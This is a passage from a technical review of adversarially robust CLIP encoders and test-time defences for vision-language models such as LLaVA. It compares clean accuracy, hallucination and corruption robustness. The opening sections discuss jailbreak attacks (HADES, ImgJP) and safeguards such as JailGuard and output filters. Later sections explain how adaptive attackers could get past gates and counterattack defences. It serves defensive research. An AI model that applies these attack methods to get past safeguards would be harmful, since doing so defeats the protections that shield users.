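| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 45.4% | 25.1% |

Malik and colleagues present the lower attack success rates as stronger protection, but resistance to tiny pixel changes can't easily explain those rates because the attack doesn't depend on such changes. The encoders with lower HADES rates also tend to be worse at reading, so part of the apparent safety may come from the model failing to read the request. Poor reading doesn't fully explain the lower rates, because Sim-CLIP reads about as poorly as the AdvXL encoders but lets through more attacks.

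AdvXLCLIP-L would make a useful test because it is more robust than the AdvXL encoders and reads text much better, scoring 39.0% on clean TextVQA. If poor reading protects the AdvXL models, AdvXLCLIP-L should be more vulnerable to HADES than they are. The 2026 jailbreak tests don't show whether it is, because they cover only VisualAdv.

Even with the best encoder in the table, nearly half the attacks succeed. For prompts about violence, the rate is 64.9%, compared with 77.2% for CLIP. An encoder's poor reading of text in images is also a bad basis for safety, since the protection fails as soon as a developer improves the encoder or an attacker uses larger letters.

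### Attacks through text, and safeguards for the language model

A jailbreak written entirely in words works just as well with FARE or AdvXLCLIP-L as with ordinary CLIP, because the user's text never passes through the image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only the visual input and that the language side needs its own defence.

Safety training of the language model addresses the problem most directly, since it makes the model less likely to comply with harmful requests even when the encoder works perfectly. It can use examples of good refusals or human ratings of the model's answers. Llama 2 received much more of this training than Vicuna, and Hossain and Imteaj suggest that this is why attacks on it succeeded less often. With ordinary CLIP, ImgJP succeeded 34% of the time against Vicuna and 28% against Llama 2. HADES (violence) succeeded 96% of the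 time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2, which is still far too high. The models also differ in size, so safety training may not explain the whole difference.

Refusals learned from typed requests evidently don't carry over fully to requests in images. Developers can add harmful image requests to the safety training, and Hossain and Imteaj mention datasets for this. They also describe methods that try to make a model unlearn harmful content, and safety instructions that a developer adds to every prompt. None of these defences requires the encoder to recognise an attack.

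JailGuard checks each input while the model is in use by making small alterations to it. If these turn an answer into a refusal, the original input was probably an attack. In the toxicity category of HADES, JailGuard lowered the attack success rate for Llama 2 from 82% to 61%, while Sim-CLIP+ lowered it only to 73.3%. But JailGuard has to generate several responses to each request, and it detects nothing if the model complies with every altered version. It would therefore probably miss many of the harmful requests that LLaVA answers without any attack.

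A filter on the finished answer avoids that dependence. These experiments used Detoxify and Beaver-7B only to score answers, but a developer could run a similar classifier before showing an answer to the user. The filter checks the answer in the same way whether the request came from typed text, printed words or a perturbed image. It will still make mistakes, and one trained to find insults may not recognise dangerous instructions.

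These safeguards complement a robust encoder, which makes it harder for a pixel pattern to override the language model's refusals. Hossain and Imteaj tested JailGuard only with ordinary CLIP, so their results don't show how well it would work with a robust encoder.

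## What does robustness cost on ordinary images?

Fine-tuned robust encoders recognise everyday objects in clear photographs almost as well as CLIP, but they do much worse on satellite pictures, aircraft, flowers and printed text. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web data avoid most of these losses, so brief fine-tuning on ImageNet is probably the main cause. Web-scale training doesn't help with low-contrast images, where some loss is probably unavoidable for an encoder that resists changes of 4/255. On unaltered images, robust encoders are clearly better than CLIP at judging which pictures look alike to people.

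### Losses by dataset

The table shows clean accuracy on nine zero-shot datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the first three encoders, all ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues measured ΔCLIP, which is larger and takes 336-pixel images.

| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| STL-10 (everyday categories) | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% | – |
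| CIFAR-10 (very small photographs) | 95.2% | 79.6% | 77.7% | 95.1% |
| Pets | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| Textures | 55.2% | 38.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% | 77.0% |
| Aircraft | 31.8% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 40.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 37.8% |

FARE⁴ does slightly better than CLIP on Caltech101 and loses only three points on STL-10. On EuroSAT, its accuracy falls to 18.3%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among the ten kinds of land use. EuroSAT accounts for more than a quarter of the accuracy that FARE⁴ loses across all 13 datasets. On aircraft, FARE⁴ loses ten points, but that is almost a third of CLIP's score.

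FARE⁴ loses 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 3.3 on STL-10. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so unfamiliar subjects can't explain the larger loss. The obvious difference is that CIFAR-10's images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10's are 96, which makes CIFAR-10's much blurrier once enlarged to 224.

As with FARE² and TeCoA², training on class names can't explain the loss on satellite pictures, because FARE⁴ does no better there than TeCoA⁴. The same is true of CIFAR-10. One possible cause is overfitting to ImageNet's images, which Wang and colleagues suspect.

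Another possible cause is lost detail. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny pixel changes can alter. They expect these features to carry little meaning, but some may hold useful detail. Suppose the only difference between two kinds of field is that one is 6 levels greener on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can shift either by 4 levels, past the midpoint between them, so no classifier can rely on that difference and withstand the attack.

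None of these groups tested the lost-detail explanation directly, and ΔCLIP's results limit how much lost detail can explain. ΔCLIP is far more robust than FARE⁴, yet it beats CLIP on cars, aircraft and textures, which all require attention to detail. Its only large loss in the table is on EuroSAT. A lack of satellite pictures on the web is not enough to explain that loss, since an ordinary OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 62.3% on EuroSAT.

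### Reading text and matching captions

Reading printed words also tests fine detail. When Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE⁴ into LLaVA, the model's score on TextVQA fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a loss of about a quarter. With TeCoA⁴, it fell to 20.7%. On the more general questions of VQAv2, LLaVA lost only 8% of its score with FARE⁴.

Retraining the language model with a robust encoder does not eliminate the loss in accuracy. Malik and colleagues retrained LLaVA with each encoder at 336 pixels and measured 42.9% on TextVQA with CLIP and 31.0% with FARE⁴, again a loss of more than a quarter. LLaVA scored 39.0% with the web-pretrained AdvXLCLIP-L and 42.3% with the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, almost level with CLIP.

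Matching images with captions shows a similar division. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 finds a correct caption for 56.4% of COCO images. The figure is 45.9% for FARE⁴, 32.9% for TeCoA⁴ and 68.4% for ΔCLIP, though part of ΔCLIP's lead again comes from its training data. Robust fine-tuning doesn't always make matching worse, however. At finding the image for a caption, the milder FARE² scores 38.6%, slightly better than the 36.5% of the CLIP model it started from.

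Accuracy falls less on science questions. On a multiple-choice set with pictures, LLaVA scored 64.5% with CLIP, 62.3% with FARE⁴ and 59.9% with TeCoA⁴. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE leaves LLaVA's reasoning intact. However, every test used the same language model, which can probably answer many of these questions from the text alone, so this is a weak test of the encoder.

### Does LLaVA invent more objects?

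POPE is a benchmark for object hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the picture. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a dog, and half of them concern objects that are present. It chooses the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. POPE calls the last group "adversarial", but the images are unaltered.

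The usual score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model confirms. A model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7. Three groups have tested LLaVA with robust encoders, and their averages over the three kinds of question agree well:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Schlarmann and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
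| CLIP | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 72.2 | 75.0 | – |
| FARE⁴ | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| ΔCLIP | – | 84.8 | – |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | – | – | 83.4 |

All three groups treat a lower score as a sign of more hallucination. But F1 also falls when a model overlooks objects that are there. Malik and colleagues report accuracy as well, which makes it possible to separate the two errors. Write h for the share of present objects that the model confirms and f for the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Because half the objects are present,

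accuracy = (1 + h − f) / 2

F1 = 2h / (1 + h + f)

Solving these for the "adversarial" questions gives the last two columns:

| Encoder in LLaVA | F1 | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed (h) | Absent objects confirmed (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.9 | 85.8% | 80% | 8% |
| FARE⁴ | 75.4 | 78.6% | 66% | 9% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 79.8 | 80.2% | 78% | 18% |

With FARE⁴, LLaVA invents objects about as often as with CLIP, but its F1 is lower because it misses a third of the objects present, compared with a fifth for CLIP. With AdvXL's ViT-g/14, LLaVA has a higher F1 than with FARE⁴ but confirms twice as many absent objects. Malik and colleagues say that AdvXL's encoders control hallucination much better than FARE⁴, but on these questions that is true only of F1. Each encoder has the same h on the questions about common objects, as it should if those questions ask about the same present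 objects.

This matters when choosing an encoder. A model that helps a blind user find a door should miss as little as possible, while one that writes evidence reports should avoid describing things that aren't in the image.

### Fog, blur and low contrast

Malik and colleagues also tested LLaVA on 15 common kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity. They measured how much of its score a model loses between the mildest and the most severe level. For captions of COCO images, the average loss was 24% with CLIP, 52% with FARE⁴ and 36% with AdvXLCLIP-L. These are some of the individual results:

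| Damage | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 47% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

FARE⁴ loses more accuracy than CLIP on 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption, all except JPEG compression and slight stretching of the image. JPEG compression makes many small changes to pixel values, so it is closer than most to what FARE⁴ was trained to resist. Strong random noise changes pixel values by far more than 4/255, which may be why FARE's training doesn't help against it. The loss from blur fits FARE's poor results on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10.

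Web pretraining narrows most of the gaps, and on noise AdvXLCLIP-L does about as well as CLIP or slightly better. The clear exception is low contrast, where AdvXLCLIP-L lost 37% of its score on both VQAv2 and OKVQA, two sets of questions about images. FARE⁴ lost 31% and 26%, and CLIP lost 13% and 16%. Malik and colleagues write that their encoders are more robust than the fine-tuned ones to every kind of image damage, but their contrast results contradict this.

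The measure starts from slightly damaged images instead of clean ones, so an encoder that had already lost most of its score at the mildest level would look stable. This weakness can't explain why the robust encoders look so bad on contrast. If anything, their total loss from clean images is larger than the measure shows.

Malik and colleagues don't explain the contrast result, but arithmetic suggests a reason. If contrast falls to 5% of its original level, a difference of 100 between a light and a dark area shrinks to 5. Most of the image then lies within 4 levels of the same grey. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 could turn any image that lies entirely within that range into plain grey. An encoder that resists every such attack must therefore give all these images nearly the same embedding as plain grey, so it can't tell them apart.

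Real encoders are not perfectly robust, so the argument doesn't predict the exact loss. But it explains why more training data don't help, and why fog, which also reduces contrast, does so much damage. Enhancing the contrast before the image reaches the encoder might help with natural fog, but it would also magnify an attacker's changes.

### Odd photographs and misleading labels

In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared 22 models on images that are difficult for reasons other than pixel attacks. Six were robust CLIP encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. The test images came from three kinds of source:

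- ImageNet-A has 7,500 real photographs that ResNet-50 models consistently misclassify but people usually recognise.
- Typographic attacks put a wrong word in the picture. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached to them, and other sets add the words digitally.
- Language-induced images come from an image generator. A search algorithm looks for prompts, such as one about green dogs stretching on a foggy day, whose pictures a classifier gets wrong.

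Jia and colleagues tested classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) and question answering. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Its classification accuracy was 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. Ordinary CLIP scored only 38.3% on the language-induced images. SigLIP2, a newer encoder without adversarial training, did best overall.

Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP can amplify natural vulnerabilities, but the lower accuracy they report doesn't necessarily show this. An encoder that recognises objects less well will score lower on RTA-100 even if the misleading labels affect it no more than before. The segmentation test also used a decoder designed for CLIP, which may suit the altered encoders less well.

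The audit covers only encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it is limited evidence about robust encoders in general. On ImageNet-A, Wang and colleagues measured 70.8% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 23.7% for FARE⁴ and 46.1% for ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP nearly matched the ordinary OpenCLIP model, which scored 46.5%, so its gap from OpenAI's model doesn't indicate a heavy loss from robust training. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tend to give its models unusually good results on this dataset. FARE⁴ started from one of those models and lost two thirds of its accuracy, so the fine-tuning is clearly responsible for its drop.

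### Where robust encoders do better

Adversarial training makes an encoder's similarity scores agree better with human judgements. Croce and colleagues tested this on sets of three images in which people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a reference. The picture whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's counts as the encoder's choice. The pictures in the NIGHTS dataset differ in features such as pose, colour, shape and the number of items, while those in BAPPS are small patches of photographs with different distortions.

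The table shows how often the ViT-L/14 encoders, which were not trained on either dataset, matched human judgments. In the attacked test, the attacker changes the reference image.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, 4/255 | BAPPS, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.7% | 0.0% | 65.6% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.2% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 89.1% | 74.9% | 74.0% |

Both training methods also raised clean accuracy in the three other CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested. TeCoA usually did better than FARE, although it preserves less of CLIP's original embedding, so preserving more of it does not always help. Robust training seems mainly to provide a better starting point, because the gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt encoder on NIGHTS itself. The ordinary version then reached 95.4% and the FARE version 95.3%.

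They suggest that the features that survive adversarial training are closer to the ones people use. Earlier work found that robust networks, like people, rely more on shape than on texture. Croce and colleagues also started from a grey image and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph, which produced a recognisable picture with FARE but noise with CLIP. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither tests whether these features cause the better agreement with people.

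Better similarity judgements could help filter images. Croce and colleagues built a detector for pornographic pictures that gives each new image the label of its closest match among 1,500 labelled ones. It caught 91.6% of unsafe images with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 92.2% with FARE, so FARE's robustness did not lower the detection rate. Under attacks of up to 8/255 meant to make unsafe images pass as safe, the detector caught 4.2% with CLIP and 75.0% with FARE. With TeCoA, it caught only 79.0% of the unaltered unsafe images. TeCoA was better at comparing similar pictures, but FARE's closeness to CLIP helped more on this task.

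### Costs of robustness and costs of ImageNet

ΔCLIP is highly robust but avoids most of the losses that FARE and TeCoA show on cars, aircraft, textures and small photographs. In LLaVA, it scores within about a point of CLIP on reading text and on POPE. Robustness at this level therefore doesn't require most of those losses, which come mainly from brief fine-tuning on ImageNet.

AdvXL's encoders, which finished their training on ImageNet, support this. LLaVA reads text much worse with them than with the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which had no final ImageNet stage. Both are adversarially trained, so robustness itself can't explain the difference, though they may also differ in other ways.

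Training against larger perturbations also lowers clean accuracy further when the training images are limited to ImageNet. With the same images, raising FARE's perturbation budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered its clean accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.6% to 58.1% on flowers.

Poor performance at low contrast is the loss most likely to come from robustness itself, since it persists after web-scale training and follows from the definition of the attack. Robustness may also cause the loss on satellite pictures, though no experiment has separated that loss from the choice of training data. ΔCLIP scores at least four points lower on ImageNet than an ordinary encoder trained on the same web data, and robustness may be the reason. Anyone who plans to use a robust encoder on foggy roads, aerial surveys or faint medical scans should test it on such images first, even if its average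 clean accuracy is good.

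## Can CLIP be defended without retraining its image encoder?

Defences that leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged can work well against attackers who don't know about them, but they have mostly done badly in the few tests against attackers who do. Adding strong random noise to every incoming image raised one CLIP model's accuracy under attack at 4/255 from almost zero to 60.5% without any training, but the attacker in that test targeted plain CLIP and ignored the noise. When Su and Balogh attacked CLIP and a test-time defence called TTC together, accuracy fell to 1.3%.

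Other methods change only the prompts or the text encoder. Learned prompts can't stop an attack from moving an image's embedding, and a robust text encoder protects only against altered text.

### Learned words in the prompt

Before the text encoder processes a description such as "a photo of a dog", it converts each word or part of a word into a vector. Adversarial prompt tuning adds vectors that training can adjust freely, so they need not correspond to any real word. Li and colleagues (2024) use as little as one such learned word. If v stands for the learned vectors, the training problem is

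min over v of the average of { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ( φ(x + δ), ψ(v, class y) ) }

where ℓ is the classification loss. Both encoders stay frozen, and the gradient passes back through the text encoder to v alone.

One learned word for ViT-L/14 consists of 768 numbers, while the image encoder has about 300 million weights. With so few numbers to learn, a small training set can be enough. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tune their prompts on a few examples per class. The compute per image falls much less than the number of trained weights, because every training step still has to attack the image through the full image encoder.

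A learned word can precede any class name, so the prompt can be used with new classes without further training. It may work less well on them, because it was trained to separate the classes in the training set. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) argue in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that prompt tuning, like adversarial fine-tuning, overfits to its training data, but they measured overfitting only in fine-tuned encoders.

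The more basic problem is that the prompt changes only the class embeddings. An attack on ordinary CLIP can still move the image's embedding just as far, and an attacker who has the prompt can run PGD against the new class embeddings. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has the model but not the user's prompts, as in one version of prompt tuning that Xing and colleagues describe. Without that assumption, a learned prompt can help a robust image encoder separate classes but can't replace the encoder.

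Changing the prompt of a multimodal language model has a similar limit. Malik and colleagues added statements to LLaVA's prompt that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarially altered, and also tried random strings or sentences before the question. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, these changes improved captioning only marginally under the ensemble attack at 8/255. They helped more when LLaVA had a robust encoder.

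### Attacking the image a second time

Xing and colleagues' method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), alters each incoming image again before CLIP classifies it. It has five steps:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image.
2. Measure how far the embedding moves, as a fraction of its original length.
3. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
4. Otherwise, run a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, again within 4/255.
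5. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the result.

With two PGD steps, the final perturbation gets 87% of the weight in the average. The counterattack needs no label because it only has to move the embedding away from its current position.

Moving the embedding away from a wrong position can lead back to the right one, probably because the original attack moved it a long way with a tiny change in the pixels. Undoing that change is therefore one of the most effective ways to move the embedding a long way again.

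Xing and colleagues compared TTC with other defences on 16 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack. They fine-tuned TeCoA and FARE on Tiny ImageNet with the same budget as the test attack. TTE, an older test-time method, combines the predictions for nine flipped or cropped versions of the image.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | Clean, settings for 4/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.1% |
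| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6% | 3.9% | 61.6% | 0.1% |
| TTE | 61.8% | 33.3% | 61.8% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 35.6% | 10.0% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 46.2% | 3.7% |

TTC appears to beat the fine-tuned encoders on both clean and attacked images, but the comparison is uneven. TeCoA and FARE are tested against fully white-box attacks, while TTC is tested against an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know a counterattack will follow.

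TTC also has drawbacks that the averages don't show. Stronger attacks need more counterattack steps, so Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five at 4/255. With five steps, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. They recommend at most three steps when the attack strength is unknown. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that TTC takes about 35 milliseconds per image, ten times as long as CLIP alone.

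Reported accuracy for TTC at 4/255 varies widely. *Beyond False Stability* gives 69.7% for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, averaged over eight datasets, while *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* gives 2.7% under PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack. In the second test, FARE lost only about two points under attack, far too little for a white-box attack at this budget. The attack images were therefore probably generated against ordinary CLIP, and TTC failed even though the attack wasn't designed to defeat it.

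With TTC, the model classified 69.7% of attacked images correctly but only 61.7% of clean ones. Without the threshold in the third step, it scored 70.9% on attacked images and 21.3% on clean ones. As with ATAC, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones means that the test did not use the strongest available attack.

Xing and colleagues describe how to attack TTC as a whole. The attacker approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step and includes that step in the loss, so that PGD searches for an image that CLIP will still misclassify after the counterattack. They give no results for this attack, but when Su and Balogh attacked the complete defence, little of TTC's robustness survived.

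### Why attacked embeddings are unstable

TTC relies on attacked embeddings being more stable than clean ones, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". Malik and colleagues found the opposite in LLaVA, where noise moved the features of attacked images much more than those of clean images. *Beyond False Stability* reconciles the two findings by measuring the drift

τ(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x + noise)‖

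at many noise strengths. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones. As the noise grows, the two curves cross, and attacked images then drift much more. The same reversal occurs with uniform and Gaussian noise, and strong changes to an image's colours or geometry also move attacked embeddings further than clean ones. The TTC paper contains signs of it too, since its own measurements show the drift of attacked images rising disproportionately under strong noise.

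Xing and colleagues use a first-order approximation to explain why weak random noise has little further effect on an attacked image. PGD follows the few directions in pixel space that change the loss fastest. Random noise spreads over all 150,528 values and has hardly any component along those directions. They argue that the attack has already used up most of the image's sensitivity along them.

Strong noise moves the image out of the small region where the attack works. The adversarial pattern changes each pixel value by at most 4 levels and works only if all those changes act together. A dog's outline is much larger and more regular, so it survives noise that disrupts the pattern.

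This explanation depends on CLIP being non-linear. In a linear encoder, the effects would simply add up:

φ(x + δ + noise) = φ(x) + φ(δ) + φ(noise)

The attack's contribution φ(δ) would be the same no matter how much noise the defender added. Noise can help only because the perturbation stops working when the surrounding pixel values change.

Malik and colleagues found that, in LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, adding noise to attacked images raised the cosine similarity between their features and those of the clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. With their robust, adversarially tuned model, the similarity is already high and noise hardly changes it. So noise repairs only part of the damage, though evidently enough for the language model to recognise much more of the picture.

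*Beyond False Stability* found no clear difference in drift between clean and attacked images for FARE or the smaller ΔCLIP, which supports the view that the instability comes from ordinary CLIP's fragility. In the same tests, FARE averaged 25.9% accuracy under attack on the eight datasets, while the ΔCLIP encoder of the same size averaged 49.9%, so ΔCLIP's lead over FARE doesn't depend on having a larger encoder.

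### Strong noise and a gate

*Beyond False Stability* found that random noise can defend CLIP when it is much stronger than the attack. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 raised accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 from 0.01% to 60.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5%. Researchers had previously dismissed random noise as a defence because they tried it at about the strength of the attack.

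To avoid damaging clean images, the paper adds a gate that measures the drift caused by test noise of up to 24/255. If the drift is above 0.85, the gate applies the defence. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image. The gate leaves about 90% of clean images unchanged. Using this gate instead of TTC's own threshold raised TTC's clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged at 69.6%.

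The gate also improved AOM, a defence that averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of an image and moves the original embedding towards that average:

new embedding = (1 − α) · original + α · average

At α = 1.4, the embedding goes past the average by 40% of the original distance to it. This gave 73.7% accuracy under attack but only 53.9% on clean images. With the gate, accuracy was 72.4% under attack and 72.9% on clean images.

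An attacker who knows about the gate only has to find an image that CLIP misclassifies and whose drift stays below 0.85, because the gate passes such images to undefended CLIP. The attacker could search for one by including the drift in the loss and averaging over many noise samples. *Beyond False Stability* instead generates its attacks on plain CLIP, on the grounds that real attackers use public models and don't know which defence is in place. That assumption is reasonable for someone who spreads ready-made adversarial images, but not for someone who studies a particular system.

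### Many views, tuned prompts and purification

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning), which Sheng, Liang and colleagues published in 2025, combines a learned prompt with a defence at test time. It makes several randomly altered views of each image and adjusts the text prompt for that image alone. It then combines the predictions for the views, giving less weight to those that seem unreliable.

*Beyond False Stability* separated these parts in a test on the same eight datasets at 4/255:

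| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Views with equal weight | 74.4% | 55.1% |
| Views weighted by reliability | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| Weighted views and prompt tuning (R-TPT) | 75.7% | 61.9% |
| R-TPT with gated TTC | 74.1% | 72.2% |

Almost all of R-TPT's robustness comes from combining views. Tuning the prompt adds less than half a point, in line with the limits of learned prompts, but probably accounts for much of the running time. R-TPT takes about 176 milliseconds per image, over 50 times as long as plain CLIP. Its main advantage over noise and TTC is that clean accuracy stays close to the undefended model's 76.1%.

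These results again come from attacks that target plain CLIP. The natural adaptive attack would average its gradient over random views so that the perturbation works on most of them. Until R-TPT is tested against this attack, its 61.9% can't be compared with the white-box accuracy of a robust encoder.

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification, usually by having a generative model, such as a diffusion model, turn the attacked image into a similar one that looks like ordinary data. Running a diffusion model for every image takes a lot of computation. *CLIPure* (2025) works in CLIP's embedding space instead of on the pixels. Purification is a test-time defence, and as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, earlier studies of image classifiers showed that adaptive attacks can defeat such defences.

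Newer test-time methods report better results under the same favourable assumption. *FPT-Noise* gains 52.4 points of robust accuracy at 1/255 and loses 1.1 points on clean images. The method in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* scored 60.3% under PGD at 4/255, but only 46.9% when the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class. Changing the attack's goal caused this 13-point drop, and neither attack was designed against the defence itself.

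Larger perturbations are a problem for methods with fixed settings. In *ReACT-CLIP*'s tests, TTE had the best clean accuracy of all the methods compared, but its accuracy under attack fell to single digits by 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255.

### Random noise before a multimodal language model

Malik and colleagues also added noise to images before LLaVA processed them. Their test was harder than most of those on CLIP because the attacker knew that the system would add noise. The ensemble attack averaged its loss over several noisy versions of each image, with a range of noise strengths that included the one the system used.

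Noise still raised LLaVA's scores under attack with ordinary CLIP from almost zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and left clean scores largely intact. This is the best evidence that a defence can work without a robust encoder. It also suggests that an attack optimised through the whole language model depends on the same fragile patterns in the image encoder as an attack on CLIP alone.

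Malik and colleagues nevertheless say that the result does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and present noise as a practical defence for when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the system processes the image. The standard adaptive attack on a noise-only defence already averages over noisy versions of the image. A stronger attack could average over more versions at each step or run for longer, and longer runs made a large difference in earlier attacks on LLaVA. Until someone tries this, noise is a reasonable stopgap for a system that can't change its encoder.

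### Test-time defences on top of a robust encoder

Xing and colleagues also applied TTC to encoders that were already robust. They still used the original CLIP to decide when to counterattack, because the fine-tuned encoders reacted too little to noise. At 1/255, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA, from 28.8% to 30.8% for PMG-AFT and from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE. Clean accuracy fell by about one point or less.

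They attribute FARE's larger gain to the fact that it kept more of CLIP's sensitivity to fine detail. FARE was also the least robust of the three encoders in this test, so more of its errors were probably fragile enough for a counterattack to reverse. In LLaVA, noise also brought only small additional gains when the encoder was robust.

FARE with TTC scored lower than ordinary CLIP with TTC, both under attack (33.9% versus 39.2%) and on clean images (49.9% versus 59.8%). Fine-tuning the encoder matters because FARE keeps its 20.0% accuracy against an attacker who has all its weights. There would be little reason to fine-tune if attackers never learned about the counterattack.

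FARE might not keep this 20.0% once TTC is added. The counterattack deliberately moves the embedding, and an attacker who anticipates the move might be able to exploit it. Anyone combining the two should attack the complete system to check that it is at least as robust as the FARE encoder alone. The encoder should be the main defense, with TTC as an addition that may stop ready-made attack images.

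### A text encoder that tolerates changed characters

CLIP also processes text that an attacker may control. Search engines and dataset filters compare text queries with images, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. Changing one letter can move the text's embedding far enough to bring up unrelated pictures.

LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), the method introduced in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applies FARE's idea to text. Its loss for a caption S is

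L(ψ, S) = max over S′ of ‖ψ(S′) − ψ₀(S)‖², with Lev(S, S′) ≤ k

where ψ is the text encoder in training and ψ₀ a frozen copy of the original. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Training uses k = 1. As with FARE, the new encoder can replace the old one in a finished system, and training needs only captions.

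An attacker can't change a letter by a small fraction, so ordinary PGD doesn't work on text. An existing attack, Charmer, tests every position in the sentence and then many characters. The number of tests depends on the sentence's length, which makes it awkward to process a whole batch together. LEAF always does the same amount of work:

1. Choose 50 random positions in the caption and put a space at each in turn.
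2. Keep the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
3. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

For a batch of 128 captions, the method takes two rounds of 6,400 sentences each. It took 3.2 seconds per batch, compared with 15.2 for the fastest version of Charmer and 118 for a more thorough one. At the chosen setting of 50, it is therefore about five times as fast as the first and 37 times as fast as the second, though the paper describes it as an order of magnitude faster. Robustness after training was almost the same, at 59.8% compared with 60.2%.

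During training, the attack is not allowed to create a new English word. Changing "cat" to "car" takes one letter but changes the meaning, so an encoder trained to ignore such changes would confuse the two. Without this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for FARE with the original text encoder.

The next table shows the four combinations of original and robust encoders for ViT-L/14. The image attacks use a budget of 2/255 on ImageNet. The text attacks change one character in each text from AG-News, a dataset for classifying news by topic.

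| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

A robust encoder protects only against attacks on its own input. Combining LEAF's text encoder with FARE's image encoder raises accuracy under text attacks by 18.7 points, but lowers ImageNet accuracy by about two points, with or without an attack. LEAF doesn't help against adversarial images when it is paired with the original image encoder. It does help against text attacks that change more characters than it was trained to resist. When an attack changes four characters, the original text encoder's accuracy on AG-News is close to zero, while LEAF still does better than both CLIP and FARE.

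For image search, the attack changed characters in a COCO query to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated text. With the original ViT-L/14 encoders, the right picture came first for 49.1% of unaltered queries and 30.7% of queries with two changed characters. With robust versions of both encoders, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%. The larger ViT-g/14 gained slightly more accuracy under attack but lost 4.7 points on unaltered queries.

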